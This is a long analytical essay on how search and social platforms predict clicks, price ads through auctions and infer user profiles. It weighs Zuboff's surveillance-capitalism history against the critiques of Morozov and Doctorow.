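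A habit that someone wants to break is an even harder case, because the system's prediction may be correct. A man who has stayed up until two o'clock watching poker every night this month will probably do it again tonight. If he would rather be asleep by eleven, a system that offers him poker at midnight has predicted his behaviour and worked against his wishes. Better data about his evenings would only make the system more effective at keeping him up. Part of him does want the poker, and his choices alone can't settle which wish a recommender ought to serve.

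Hu and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in their own test, which measured how well the model predicted what people would do next. They acknowledged that this "is not the purpose of a recommender system", which should lead people to things they would not otherwise have found. They saw no way to measure such discovery without studying and questioning users in depth. As a partial remedy, they left out programmes people had already watched, which they believed brought the test closer to measuring it.

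The paper also describes a way to show the reasons for each recommendation, meant to build trust and help people judge how much weight to give it. The model could trace *Spider-Man* back to the *Batman* and *Superman* series that a viewer had watched. Someone who sees that list can at least recognise a child's cartoons and discount the suggestion, but the poker player would find nothing to correct in his.

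## Signals used to sell, target and price advertisements

Search engines sold advertisers places on their results pages before they began predicting what people would click. The first company to succeed at selling these places relied on little more than the query. A company that can predict clicks also has something valuable to sell to advertisers.

### From GoTo to AdWords

Idealab, a Californian company that started internet businesses, announced the search engine GoTo.com in February 1998. Websites could bid against one another for places in its results (InternetNews, *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory*, 1998). Some histories date GoTo.com to 1997, probably because the site went live that September.

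On GoTo.com, each advertiser chose its search terms and how much to pay per visitor, and the highest bidder was listed first. A search for "golf clubs" returned about 240 sites. The top site paid $1.48 per visitor and the 100th paid 1 cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther*.

Ranking search results by payment suited people who wanted to buy something. According to the textbook chapter *Advertising as the economic model*, someone who types "golf clubs" is more likely to be about to buy a set than someone reading golf news, and a shop that pays $1.48 for that person's visit presumably sells them. GoTo took in $3.6 million in the second quarter of 1999, compared with $19,000 a year earlier, and more than 90% of its income came from paid placement (InternetNews' *GoTo.com Going in Right Direction* (1999)).

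Google kept its advertisements separate from its organic results. According to Zuboff's chapter *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, Google's founders and most of its early seven-person advertising team disliked advertising. In August 2000 the company announced sponsored links, which appeared above the results. On 23 October it added AdWords, which let anyone with $50 buy a text advertisement beside the results without speaking to a salesperson. Search Engine Land reports that about 350 advertisers had tried it during a month of testing.

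AdWords first charged advertisers $10 to $15 per thousand showings, whether or not anyone clicked (InternetNews' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000)). At $10, an advertiser paid $1 a click if its link drew 10 clicks per thousand showings, and 25 cents if it drew 40. Google earned the same either way, so the advertiser bore the whole risk that an ad would draw few clicks.

On 20 February 2002, Google (2002) announced AdWords Select, a new version of AdWords that charged advertisers only for clicks. Google now bore the risk that users would not click, so it ranked advertisements by a combination of bid and click-through rate. Its rival Overture, formerly GoTo, still ranked them by bid alone.

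Google didn't explain in the announcement how it combined the two numbers. InternetNews' *Google Edges Closer to Overture Formula* described a rule that gave the top three places to the highest bidders and ordered them by clicks. Economists who later studied the system say Google multiplied the two numbers, and this version became well known.

Paid search grew from $300 million in 2001 to $2.5 billion in 2003, or from 4% of internet advertising to 35%, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). The rest of online advertising shrank over the same period. Some search engines had not clearly marked their paid listings, and in July 2002 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned search companies to label any result that payment had helped to place.

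### How the auction sets a price

GoTo's original auction charged each advertiser what it had bid, which made prices unstable. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) explains why, using an example in which three advertisers compete for two places. The upper place gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 100. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $4 to the second and $2 to the third.

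The second advertiser bids $2.01, just enough to beat the third. The first bids $2.02 to take the top place, the second responds with $2.03, and they keep outbidding each other by a cent. When the top place costs about $3, the second advertiser makes more money by dropping back to $2.01 and accepting fewer clicks. The first can then drop to $2.02, and the bids start rising again.

Advertisers bought software to adjust their bids automatically, which could greatly reduce the search engine's revenue. If only the first advertiser has a fast program and the others change their bids once a day, no advertiser gains by raising a bid, and the search engine may never earn more than $2.02 a click.

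Google responded with the generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the one below. In the same example, with honest bids of $10, $4 and $2, the first advertiser pays $4 a click and the second pays $2 (ignoring the extra cent that search engines usually added). Neither gains by lowering its bid a few cents, because its own bid doesn't set its price. Overture, which Yahoo bought, later adopted the same principle.

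Google's version ranks advertisements by b × e, where b is the bid and e is the predicted click-through rate. The price per click is

(b × e of the next advertiser down) ÷ (the advertiser's own e)

This is the lowest bid that would have kept the advertiser in its place. Suppose three bootmakers compete for "waterproof hiking boots":

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click-through rate | Bid × rate |
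|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 1% | 4 cents |
| B | $1.50 | 4% | 6 cents |
| C | $1.00 | 2% | 2 cents |

B comes first. To stay ahead of A, it needs a score of at least 4 cents, so it pays 4 cents divided by its 4% click rate, or $1 a click. A thousand showings bring 40 clicks and earn the search engine $40. If the engine ranked by bid alone, A would come first and pay B's bid of $1.50 a click, but a thousand showings would bring only 10 clicks and $15.

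Adding a second place narrows the revenue gap between the two ranking methods but does not close it. If an advertisement there gets half as many clicks as it would at the top, ranking by bid alone earns $35 from the two places together, with B in second place paying C's bid of $1 for each of 20 clicks. Ranking with click prediction earns $50, with A in second place paying $2 for each of 5 clicks. This comparison holds the bids fixed, whereas real advertisers would change theirs if the rules changed.

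Google's advertising material cited Nobel Prize-winning economics and William Vickrey, who had shown that in a second-price auction for a single item, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Edelman and colleagues show that this no longer holds when several places are for sale. In a version of their example, the top place gets 200 clicks an hour, the next gets 199, and the first advertiser values a click at $10. If everyone bids honestly, that advertiser pays $4 a click and makes a profit of $1,200 an hour. If it bids only $3, it drops to second place, pays $2 a click and makes $1,592.

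By contrast, advertisers in an older design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. Each advertiser pays the value that the others lose because it takes part. In the original example, if the first advertiser left, the second would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the third would get a place with 100 clicks worth $2 each. The first advertiser therefore pays $600 an hour, compared with $800 under Google's rule. Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines avoided this design because it is hard to explain to advertisers and would bring in less money until advertisers raised their bids.

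In *Position Auctions*, Varian (2005) used 2,425 Google auctions from a single day to test whether real advertisers bid as the theory predicts. Hal Varian was Google's chief economist and had access to data that outsiders lacked.

His test used the cost of extra clicks. In the example with honest bids, the lower position costs $200 for 100 clicks and the upper one costs $800 for 200, so the extra 100 clicks cost $6 each. The advertiser who values a click at $10 would find that worth paying, but the one who values it at $4 would not. If all advertisers are content with their positions, extra clicks should cost more towards the top of the page. If they don't, some advertiser has bought expensive clicks while passing up cheaper ones.

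The prices mostly followed this pattern. Where they didn't, Varian calculated how much he would have to adjust the quality figures to make the prices fit, and the average adjustment was 5.8%. For one search term, he estimated that a click was worth about a dollar to advertisers, who were paying around 50 cents. The test supports the view that advertisers acted sensibly in their own interest, but it doesn't measure how much the people who clicked benefited.

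### Where a click stops being a benefit

Predicting clicks helps the bootmakers' customers as well as the search engine. Bids alone would give the best position to A, whose advertisement 99 out of 100 people ignore, but click prediction gives it to B, whose advertisement is four times as likely to interest them. The search engine improves its predictions using the choices of everyone who searched for boots and clicked or ignored an earlier advertisement, much as it used what earlier searchers typed to correct "waterprof".

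Google's method does not always put the most relevant advertisement first, although the company said in 2002 that it "ensures that users see the most relevant ads first". In the bootmakers example, A ranks above C because its bid is four times as high, even though people are twice as likely to click C. A company that wanted only to show the advertisements most likely to interest people would rank them by click-through rate alone.

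The formula also gives advertisers a strong reason to attract clicks. If B rewrites its advertisement and the predicted rate rises from 4% to 5%, its price falls from $1 to 80 cents. Google still earns $40 per thousand showings, but B now gets 50 clicks for that money instead of 40. B might achieve this by mentioning that its boots come in wide fittings, which helps people with wide feet, or by promising a discount that applies to only one pair, which misleads people.

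Charging for clicks discourages some misleading advertisements. B pays for every disappointed visitor, so it loses money on a misleading advertisement that brings no sales. The charge doesn't deter an advertiser that can profit from the people it misleads.

Even honest advertisers can have reasons to bid more that don't help the customer. Suppose two shops sell the same boots, and one in 20 visitors to each shop buys a pair. The first shop makes $20 on each sale, so it can afford to pay up to $1 a click. The second charges $50 more and makes $70, so it can afford $3.50. If their advertisements are equally attractive, the auction ranks the more expensive shop first. The higher price would probably put off some buyers, but the second shop could still outbid the first even if only one visitor in 40 bought a pair.

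A bid measures how much the advertiser expects to gain from a click, and the click-through rate measures how often people click, whether the ad lured them or gave them a useful suggestion. Neither measures whether people were better off afterwards. A shopper who clicks, notices the high price and goes back to the results has lost little, but Google still charges the advertiser for the click.

Google later combined the click-through rate with other measures, including the relevance of the advertisement's text and the quality of the page it led to, and called the result a quality score. Unlike a score based only on clicks, it can lower the position of an advertisement that attracts clicks and then disappoints people. The added measures also made the score harder for advertisers to check. A company that controls a secret part of the formula can raise prices without announcing a new rule. The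 US District Court for the District of Columbia examined Google's "pricing knobs" when it considered what the company charged.

### Matching advertisements to pages and people

Search engines can match advertisements to a user's query, but most web pages have no query. In February 2003, Google began matching advertisements to the content of pages on other companies' sites, so an article about a mountain walk might carry an advertisement for boots. It then opened the system to smaller sites through a self-service programme called AdSense, which paid them for each click. ClickZ's *Google Starts Self-Service for Content Ads* mentions that some advertisers worried visitors from hobby sites would not become customers. Google let advertisers opt out, and said that few had.

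Many people who read about mountains have no plans to buy boots, so finding out more about the reader can improve the odds of showing an ad to a likely buyer. Others had this idea before Google. The patent *Consumer profiling and advertisement selection system* refers to an existing product from the advertising company DoubleClick, which Google acquired in 2008. The product compared the profile an advertiser wanted with those of individual users and delivered a suitable banner.

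On 31 December 2003, Google filed a US patent application for its own approach, which is listed in the European register as *Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising* (2006). The application describes a profile as a list of attributes, each with a value and a score for how likely that value is to be correct. For example, an entry might record that someone lives in San Francisco, with a probability of 0.9.

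The attributes can include age, sex, income, reading level and interests. The profile can also draw on past queries, the words on websites the person has visited, purchases, documents viewed or edited, and advertisements seen and clicked. The application allows for storing the profile on the person's own computer or on a company's servers, and suggests leaving out identifying details for privacy.

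Most people never supply such information. The application notes that they may not be asked, may decline, or may give answers that are false or out of date. It therefore proposes inferring the missing information, starting with the person's own searches. A program trained on other people's records might estimate a 0.8 probability that a person is a woman from her queries about women's health.

The next step uses the company that people keep online. The software draws a network in which each person and each web page is a point. It connects people to the pages that came up in their searches, with a stronger connection if they clicked, and connects pages that link to each other. Each page has a profile too, based partly on its visitors. The software then updates everyone's profile using a formula such as

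new profile = 0.7 × initial profile + 0.3 × average of the neighbours' profiles

Suppose a woman's searches suggest a probability of 0.2 that she is interested in mountaineering, but the pages she has opened average 0.8. Her new score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.38. The software can update the pages' profiles in the same way, and it might repeat the whole calculation 50 times. Information then spreads from people to pages and on to other people, so the software could assign her a probable age and income based on strangers who read the same articles.

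To choose an advertisement, the software compares the profiles of the person, the page they are reading and the page the advertisement leads to, along with the advertiser's description of its intended audience, if there is one. One suggested weighting gives half of the total to comparisons that involve the person and half to comparisons that involve only the page and the advertisement. The software can combine this total with the bid and the click-through rate. If the person clicks, it increases the weight of the attributes that led to the choice.

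The method resembles collaborative filtering but also produces a description of the person, not only a prediction. It can help users too. In the application's example, someone who has been searching for Apple computers and types "jaguar" probably means the operating system, not the animal. But its errors could spread. If a man looked up his wife's symptoms, the formula would rate him as more likely to be a woman and pass part of that mistake on to the pages he read.

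A patent application doesn't show that a company did what it describes, although Zuboff treats this one as important evidence that Google had changed direction. In March 2009, Google began testing a product of this general kind, which it called interest-based advertising, on YouTube and its partners' websites. It used a cookie to record which kinds of pages a browser had visited and assigned the browser to categories such as sport or gardening. People could view their categories, change them or opt out.

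*Generating user profiles* (Wang, Sirajuddin and colleagues, 2013), a later Google patent, describes inferring interests from three kinds of event: viewing a page, clicking an advertisement, and a conversion, which is the purchase or other result the advertiser wanted. Conversions are better evidence than clicks of what someone is willing to buy. The advertising company also learns from them what happens on the advertiser's site after the click, which a search engine's own logs don't record.

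### Meta's auction

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, show advertisements to people who are mostly looking at posts and haven't asked for anything. Meta therefore relies much more than a search engine does on predicting how each person will respond. It tells advertisers that its auction picks the advertisement with the highest total value, where

total value = bid × estimated action rate + advertisement quality

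The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking, watching a video or making a purchase. An advertiser that wants sales can ask Meta to look for likely buyers rather than people who click on ads but don't buy.

Edelman and colleagues pointed out that advertisers naturally think in terms of cost per sale, while search engine companies think in terms of income per search. Payment per click is a compromise between the two. Multiplying a bid for a sale by the chance of a sale converts the advertiser's unit into the platform's, so an advertiser seeking purchases can compete with one seeking video views.

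The quality term is meant to represent the viewer's interests. Meta bases it on signs such as people hiding an advertisement, and on features such as sensational language or a headline that withholds the main point. Because Meta adds this term rather than multiplying by it, it works like a subsidy or a fine each time the advertisement is shown.

In an invented example, a seller of miracle insoles bids $20 for a sale and has a 0.2% chance of making one, so its bid is worth 4 cents. Meta deducts 1 cent because many people hide the advertisement, leaving 3 cents. A bootmaker bids $10 with a 0.3% chance of a sale, which is worth 3 cents, and wins because Meta adds half a cent for quality. But if the insoles are profitable enough for their seller to bid $30, its total after the deduction rises to 5 cents and it wins instead.

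How well the formula protects users therefore depends on the size of the quality term relative to the bids. Meta sets that size and doesn't publish it. A large term would reduce Meta's revenue in the short run, since it would sometimes have to turn down the highest bidder. The term also covers only annoyances that Meta measures. If someone buys the insoles, finds them useless and never reports it, the purchase still counts as a successful prediction.

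### How much search advertising depends on profiles

Practically all search advertising is matched to a query, because the query makes an advertisement eligible to appear. Elsewhere, on news sites, video services and social media, advertisements are mainly matched to a page or a person. In search, Google uses facts about the person when it scores the eligible advertisements. Google doesn't publish how often these facts change which advertisement wins, so nobody outside the company can say what share of search advertising depends on them.

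In the monopoly case against Google, the government and the states stressed the difference between what a user has just typed and what software infers the user wants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) argues that limits on tracking cookies do not affect search advertisements, because these are targeted by query. The plaintiffs had an interest in arguing this because they needed to show that search advertising was a separate market, and the court agreed that it was.

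Search appears to have brought in roughly four-fifths of Google's advertising income. According to the court's 2024 findings, nearly 80% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, came from digital advertising, and an internal document attributed about 66% of the company's revenue over more than ten years to search advertising. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, so the four-fifths share is an estimate.

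Google's most profitable advertisements are the ones that least need a personal profile. Advertisers will bid to reach someone who searches for "waterproof hiking boots" even if Google has no history for that person. The auction still depends heavily on behavioural signals, because Google predicts click-through rates from the pooled records of millions of earlier searches. A law that banned personal profiles but allowed those pooled records would harm Meta's advertising much more than Google's search business.

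## Did Google turn from its users to its advertisers? The dispute over the history

By February 2002, Google was using records of clicks to help decide which advertisements to show first. Zuboff sees this as part of a larger change, in which a company that had worked for its users began working for advertisers. Her account in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* rests on four claims:

1. At first, Google used all its behavioural data to improve the service.
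2. The collapse of internet shares in April 2000, and the pressure from investors that followed, ended this arrangement.
3. Google had more behavioural data than the service needed, and used the surplus to predict what people would do, so that it could sell those predictions to advertisers.
4. Users, who had never been Google's customers, became a source of raw material for the products it sold to advertisers.

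The third claim is the hardest to test, because it depends on what counts as a surplus.

### What counts as a surplus

Zuboff calls the early arrangement the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle". Data improves the service, and the better service attracts more searches, but the cycle also requires that all the behavioural data go back into the service. By this definition, it ends as soon as Google uses any of the data for something else, even if the service keeps improving.

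Zuboff calls the data that made the new business possible "behavioral surplus". In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), she defines it as data reserves that are "more than what is required for product and service improvements". In her chapter, she uses the term more loosely, for data "available for uses beyond service improvement".

The two definitions give different answers for the shopper who typed "waterprof hiking boots". Google needs the record of that search to correct spelling and rank pages. If it also uses the record to predict clicks on bootmakers' advertisements, the record is not surplus under the first definition, because Google needs all of it for search. It is surplus under the second, because Google also has another use for it.

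Zuboff writes that serving users with good results "used up" the value of their data. But a company can use the same log to correct spelling and to target advertising, and neither use leaves less data for the other. Strictly speaking, a surplus has to be data that Google would not have collected or kept for search alone, such as records of what people buy on an advertiser's site after clicking through.

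How long Google keeps its records is another possible test. When asked in 2009 why Google stored search histories, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, replied that search engines do keep such information for some time. Zuboff answers that surveillance capitalism retains the data and search engines do not. That goes too far, since Google trained Navboost, its click-based ranking system, on 18 months of logs until 2017. A search engine has good reason to keep records for a year or two, though it's harder to see why it would need them indefinitely.

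### Google's turn to advertising, 2000 to 2003

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | Internet shares collapse |
| August 2000 | Google announces sponsored links above its results |
| October 2000 | Google launches AdWords and charges advertisers by the showing |
| March 2001 | Eric Schmidt joins as chairman |
| August 2001 | Schmidt becomes chief executive |
| February 2002 | Google starts ranking advertisements by bid and click-through rate together |
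| February 2003 | Google starts matching advertisements to pages on other companies' sites |
| December 2003 | Google applies for a patent on inferring user profiles for advertising |
| March 2009 | Google starts testing interest-based advertising |

The first claim is too strong even on Zuboff's own evidence. She writes that Google initially stored its logs haphazardly and ignored them, until engineers such as Amit Patel saw what they could reveal. She also says that a little of Google's earliest income came from advertisements linked to search terms, and that Google could track who clicked on them. Google was founded in 1998 and launched AdWords in 2000, so if it ever used its logs only for search, it did so for two years at most.

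Most of Google's early income came from licensing its search engine to other companies, including Yahoo. Anything Google learned from its logs also improved the product these companies paid for, although Zuboff describes the cycle as standing outside the market. Paying customers were already benefiting from users' data, but in this case the users benefited in the same way.

Zuboff's second claim, about investors, is more convincing. Google's backers included John Doerr and Michael Moritz, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, and both thought the founders were moving too slowly. Some investors threatened to withdraw their support. Zuboff describes the founders as declaring a "state of exception", an emergency that justified suspending their own principles, including their public opposition to advertising.

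Sponsored links appeared four months after the crash, so the timing fits. But GoTo had shown in 1999, while internet shares were still booming, that a search engine could make money from advertisers, and Google might well have followed it without the crash. Moritz later recalled that Google's founders had seen the model used by GoTo, by then renamed Overture, improved it and made it their own. Zuboff says Moritz credited the discovery of behavioural surplus most of all, but the passage she quotes from him doesn't mention data.

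On the third claim, Zuboff is right that Google found a new and profitable use for behavioural data when it began predicting clicks on advertisements. However, she describes the change as a move from advertisements linked to keywords to advertisements targeted at individuals, and the record for these years doesn't support that. Advertisers kept buying keywords. Google applied for its patent on user profiles only at the end of 2003, and began testing interest-based advertising more than five years later. Zuboff is closer to the record in her 2019 article, where she describes Google using behavioural data to match advertisements with keywords.

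Zuboff also treats the growth in Google's income as proof of the surplus's effect. Income rose from $86 million in 2001 to $347 million in 2002 and $1.5 billion in 2003. But Google made its first profit in 2001, when it still charged advertisers each time an ad was shown and had not yet introduced the formula that she calls pivotal. Part of the later growth came from the market, since spending on paid search rose about eightfold between 2001 and 2003. Google's income rose about seventeenfold. Click prediction is a plausible reason it outgrew the market, though more users and advertisers would also have helped.

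### The Carol Brady episode

One morning Google's logs team found that "carol brady maiden name" had become the most popular search. The searches came in five bursts, each starting at 48 minutes past the hour. A television quiz had asked for the 1970s comedy character's maiden name, and viewers had searched for the answer as the programme aired in each time zone, ending with Hawaii.

Zuboff places the broadcast in April 2002, which she calls part of the "watershed year" in which surveillance capitalism took root. She also says that it happened a month after Google hired Schmidt as chairman, but that was in March 2001, so the two dates conflict. *Postcards From Planet Google* (Lee, 2002), the New York Times article that Zuboff relies on for the story, dates the broadcast to 22 April 2001.

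The correct date, April 2001, slightly helps her argument because it puts the episode ten months before Google began ranking advertisements by clicks. In April 2002, the episode would have come two months after that change, too late to have inspired it. But nothing in the article connects the episode to the change. The logs showed what thousands of strangers were watching on television, which is different from predicting whether one of them will click on an advertisement.

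Zuboff also uses the article as evidence that Google's executives were reluctant to discuss their commercial plans. She quotes one of them, Craig Silverstein, as seeing "tremendous opportunity with this data". In Lee's article, Silverstein then adds, "The challenge is defining what we want to do." The passage is about selling information on trends to retailers and entertainment companies, and Silverstein may simply not have known whether Google would do so.

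Her broader charge is that Google changed course in secret. She cites Douglas Edwards, a former executive, who recalled that Larry Page, one of the founders, opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and had doubts even about the display of live searches in Google's lobby. This is good evidence that Page wanted to avoid attention, but Google still disclosed some of what it was doing. The display was still running in late 2002, when Google let a reporter watch it and interview the logs team. The reporter's article explained that Google recorded each search with its time, the computer's internet address and the sites the user clicked. Google had also announced that year that clicks would affect the ranking of advertisements, though it did not give the formula.

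### Raw material or one side of a market

The fourth claim is partly factual, since advertisers pay Google and people who search on it don't. Zuboff rejects the common saying that users are therefore the product. In her view, the products are predictions of what people will do, and users supply the raw material for them.

Economists usually describe a company like Google as a two-sided market, a business that serves two groups who need each other and charges them different prices. A free newspaper, for example, gives readers the news and charges shops for reaching them, but it doesn't learn which articles each reader lingered over. Zuboff argues that the two-sided market description leaves out how Google took what people did outside any market and turned it into a commodity without asking them.

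Zuboff's objection is strong as a point about consent but weaker as a point about how well Google treats its users, because a company that needs their data has to keep them coming back. She accepts this, writing that some of the data still went into the service after the turn, and that improving the service became a way to attract more data. Evidence from Google's monopoly trial is consistent with this, as the company was still using clicks to rank pages more than twenty years later.

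Zuboff is right that between 2000 and 2002 Google gained advertisers as a large new group of paying customers and began using behavioural signals on their behalf. Her stronger claim, that Google served only its users until it reversed course, depends on a definition of the cycle that Google may never have met.

### Morozov: ordinary capitalism

The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the theory from the left in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a long essay for the American magazine The Baffler. He credits Zuboff with thoroughly examining why companies that depend on advertising want ever more data, but disputes her larger claim that this amounts to a new kind of capitalism with its own laws.

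*Capitalism's new clothes* (cristobalrn, 2021), a detailed Spanish summary of Morozov's essay, explains that he divides Zuboff's theory into three theses. The first only describes what companies such as Google and Facebook do to their users, and Morozov largely accepts it. The second holds that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism and that companies must now follow its imperatives to extract data and predict behaviour. This would be a major discovery, but he finds that Zuboff asserts it without testing it against other explanations. When she lacks evidence, he says, she falls back on a circular third thesis, that surveillance capitalists do what they do because surveillance capitalism requires it.

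Morozov offers a simpler explanation: technology companies, like other companies, want long-term profits, and they pursue them by outgrowing rivals, pushing costs onto other people and using political influence. They collect data and try to change behaviour when that helps. Amazon, for example, has used data from its Kindle e-readers both to recommend books and to sell advertising. Zuboff treats the first use as part of a benign form of capitalism and the second as part of a malign one, but the same desire for sales and market share explains both. Uber fits her scheme even less well, because it lost billions of dollars a year trying to beat its competitors in a contest that had little to do with advertising.

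He also thinks her focus on users hides other people whose work Google profits from, such as its engineers and the owners of the websites it indexes for free. *Shoshana Zuboff's The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Morgan, 2019) quotes him as saying that anyone unwilling to discuss capitalism itself had "better keep quiet about surveillance capitalism".

Historians have raised a related objection. Lipartito (2021) points out in *Surveillance Capitalism* that Americans were condemning credit-reporting agencies as spies in the mid-19th century, and that marketing departments have studied customers and used the results in advertising for more than a century. The historian Sarah Igo writes, "Watching has always been the business of business," in an afterword to *Surveillance Capitalism in America*, edited by Josh Lauer and Kenneth Lipartito.

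Zuboff's chapter offers a partial reply. She accepts that companies still compete and seek profit as they always have, but argues that these old motives now operate within a new system, as Henry Ford's did when he adopted mass production. Ford's desire for profit doesn't explain the assembly line. She also insists that particular people chose this system at a particular time, and that digital technology did not require it.

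The comparison with Ford is fair, and it shows the weakness of Morozov's explanation. A wish for profit is consistent with almost anything Google might have done in 2000, including charging for searches, so it can't explain why the company sold clicks instead. Zuboff's account of the financial crisis, the founders' doubts and the available data better explains that choice. Morozov has the stronger case on what companies will do next. If they can earn more from cloud computing or subscriptions than from advertising, his theory predicts that they will switch, whereas Zuboff's imperative to accumulate behavioural surplus should hold them back.

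### Doctorow: monopoly and oversold targeting

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, shares Zuboff's alarm about large technology companies, but he believes their power comes from monopoly, whereas she believes it comes from using data to control people's behaviour. He summarises the disagreement in *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), a post on his blog, Pluralistic.

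Doctorow first argues, in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism* (2020), that critics of technology companies distrust nearly everything the companies say about themselves, yet believe what the companies tell advertisers about how well their products persuade people. Sales material is weak evidence of what a product can do. Large sales don't prove that it works either, since advertisers may be mistaken or may have no alternative.

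Doctorow argues that most targeting consists of finding people who already want something. A company that advertises nappies near a maternity ward hasn't changed anyone's mind. Online advertisers can do the same with far more information, which he calls creepy but not mind control. Some techniques do push people into decisions they would otherwise avoid, such as a countdown clock on a checkout page, but he thinks most people soon get used to them. The games company Zynga, for example, lost half its users within two years of its peak. Doctorow suggests that companies may want so much data because each new trick wears off so quickly.

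Doctorow adds that even a large improvement can leave advertising ineffective in absolute terms. Suppose one person in a thousand buys a product after seeing an advertisement, and better targeting raises that to three. The other 997 still ignore it, so the advertisement hardly controls people. But a shop that shows it to a million people now makes 3,000 sales instead of 1,000, and will pay the platform much more. Doctorow's argument therefore refutes Zuboff's most dramatic claims, such as that "mathematical certainty" would replace guesswork in advertising, but not her historical ones, because Google needed only to predict clicks somewhat better than its rivals did.

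Doctorow thinks monopoly explains more, because it works whether or not anyone is persuaded. If a company that handles most of the world's searches puts wrong answers at the top, many people will believe them because they see nothing else. He puts Google's share of searches at more than 86%, and says that monopoly causes surveillance capitalism.

Google began to use clicks for advertising between 2000 and 2002, before it dominated search, so monopoly doesn't explain that change. It was then a young company with larger rivals, and analysts doubted that it could make money. Zuboff argues that the advertising income helped it to become dominant. Monopoly better explains what came later, when users and advertisers had fewer alternatives. Weak competition law also let Google buy other companies with useful data, including DoubleClick.

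The disagreement matters for policy. Doctorow wants governments to break up the largest companies. According to cristobalrn's summary, Zuboff thinks this would do little good if it left ten surveillance capitalists in place of two, and she proposes new rights over personal experience instead. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022), she blames American democracy for letting surveillance capitalism grow. In Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes both that surveillance capitalism is unethical in its own ways and that monopoly does great damage.

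### Enshittification, a rival sequence

Doctorow later proposed his own history of how platforms decline, a process he named "enshittification" in 2022 and explained in a January 2023 essay about TikTok. In his account, a platform starts by treating its users well, often at a loss, until they would find it hard to leave. It then treats them worse to benefit its business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers also depend on the platform, it takes as much as it can from them too and keeps the gains.

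The first two steps in Doctorow's account resemble Zuboff's history, but the third does not. Zuboff portrays advertisers as Google's real customers, while Doctorow expects Google to exploit them next.

Google's record offers some support for his sequence. Varian estimated that advertisers on one search term paid about half of what a click was worth to them, which seems to fit the generous middle stage. The court later found higher prices and poorer information for advertisers, which seems to fit the third stage. But one search term is weak evidence for a whole period, and Google kept improving its results for users while it built its advertising business.

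The sequence is also easy to fit to any company in hindsight, because happy users can be taken as a sign of the first stage and complaints as a sign that the company has moved on. Doctorow avoids this problem by naming what normally restrains companies: competitors, regulators, employees who object, and tools such as ad blockers that let users protect themselves. His theory then predicts that service will get worse after these restraints weaken, which can be tested by comparing the dates.

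### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Zuboff and Doctorow would both expect Google to add another advertisement at the top of the results page, so its appearance doesn't favour one account over the other. Their predictions differ in other situations.

| Situation | Zuboff's account | Doctorow's account |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers come to depend on Google | Google keeps serving their demand for predictions | Google charges them more and gives them less |
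| Users lose their alternatives, but Google gains no new data | Little change | Service gets worse |
| Search becomes competitive, still funded by advertising | More companies collect behavioural data | Companies compete by treating users better |
| A law bans personal profiles, but Google stays dominant | Much of the harm ends | Most of the harm continues |

The court's findings on advertising prices only moderately favour Doctorow in the first situation. Zuboff never claimed that advertisers got everything they wanted, and she mentions their complaints that Google's quality score was a black box.

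The timing of any decline in the quality of Google's results could settle more of the dispute, if researchers could separate the effects of Google's own decisions from those of spreading spam. A decline mainly in the early 2000s, when Google was short of money and had many rivals, would support Zuboff. Doctorow's explanation would be better if the results got worse only after those rivals had declined.

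The order to share Google's search data may provide a test of the third situation. Companies that receive the data could attract users by promising to collect less about them, as Doctorow would expect. If they build advertising profiles instead, that would support Zuboff's warning about ten surveillance capitalists.

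## Whether funding by advertising makes results worse for users

In 1998, two years before Google launched AdWords, the company's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They wrote this in an appendix about how search engines make money, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that described their prototype.

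Brin and Page gave the example of a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype. The top result was a study of how phones distract drivers, which ranked highly because of the links pointing to it. They thought that a company selling advertisements to phone makers would struggle to justify this result to those advertisers.

They also worried that payment would influence the ranking itself. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and the outcry helped to ruin it. A more careful company could slightly raise the scores of friendly businesses and slightly lower those of competitors, which even experts would find hard to detect.

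Bias could also come from leaving poor results unfixed. Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that name. A better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and might have lost the income from it. They argued that, in general, the better the results are, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. They made an exception for advertisers who want to win customers from a rival or have something new to sell.

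All this concerns incentives, and other incentives can outweigh them. An engine gains nothing by neglecting its results if its users then leave.

### When a worse result pays

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien examined this trade-off in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011). An intermediary diverts search when it makes people look further than they would like before they find what they came for, much as a supermarket does by keeping the milk at the back of the shop. Diversion earns the intermediary more from each visit but discourages some people from visiting.

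Suppose a search engine earns $40 from every thousand searches when it puts the best result first, and $50 when it puts advertisements above that result. Adding the advertisements increases its revenue as long as it loses fewer than a fifth of its searches, because 800 searches at the higher rate also bring in $40. It might well lose that many if people can easily switch to an equally good engine. But if they have no good alternative, or never change the search engine that came with their phone, it can make the page much worse before its revenue falls below the original level.

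Hagiu and Jullien also identify a less obvious motive for diverting shoppers. The order in which shoppers reach shops affects the prices the shops set, so an intermediary can use diversion to influence those prices.
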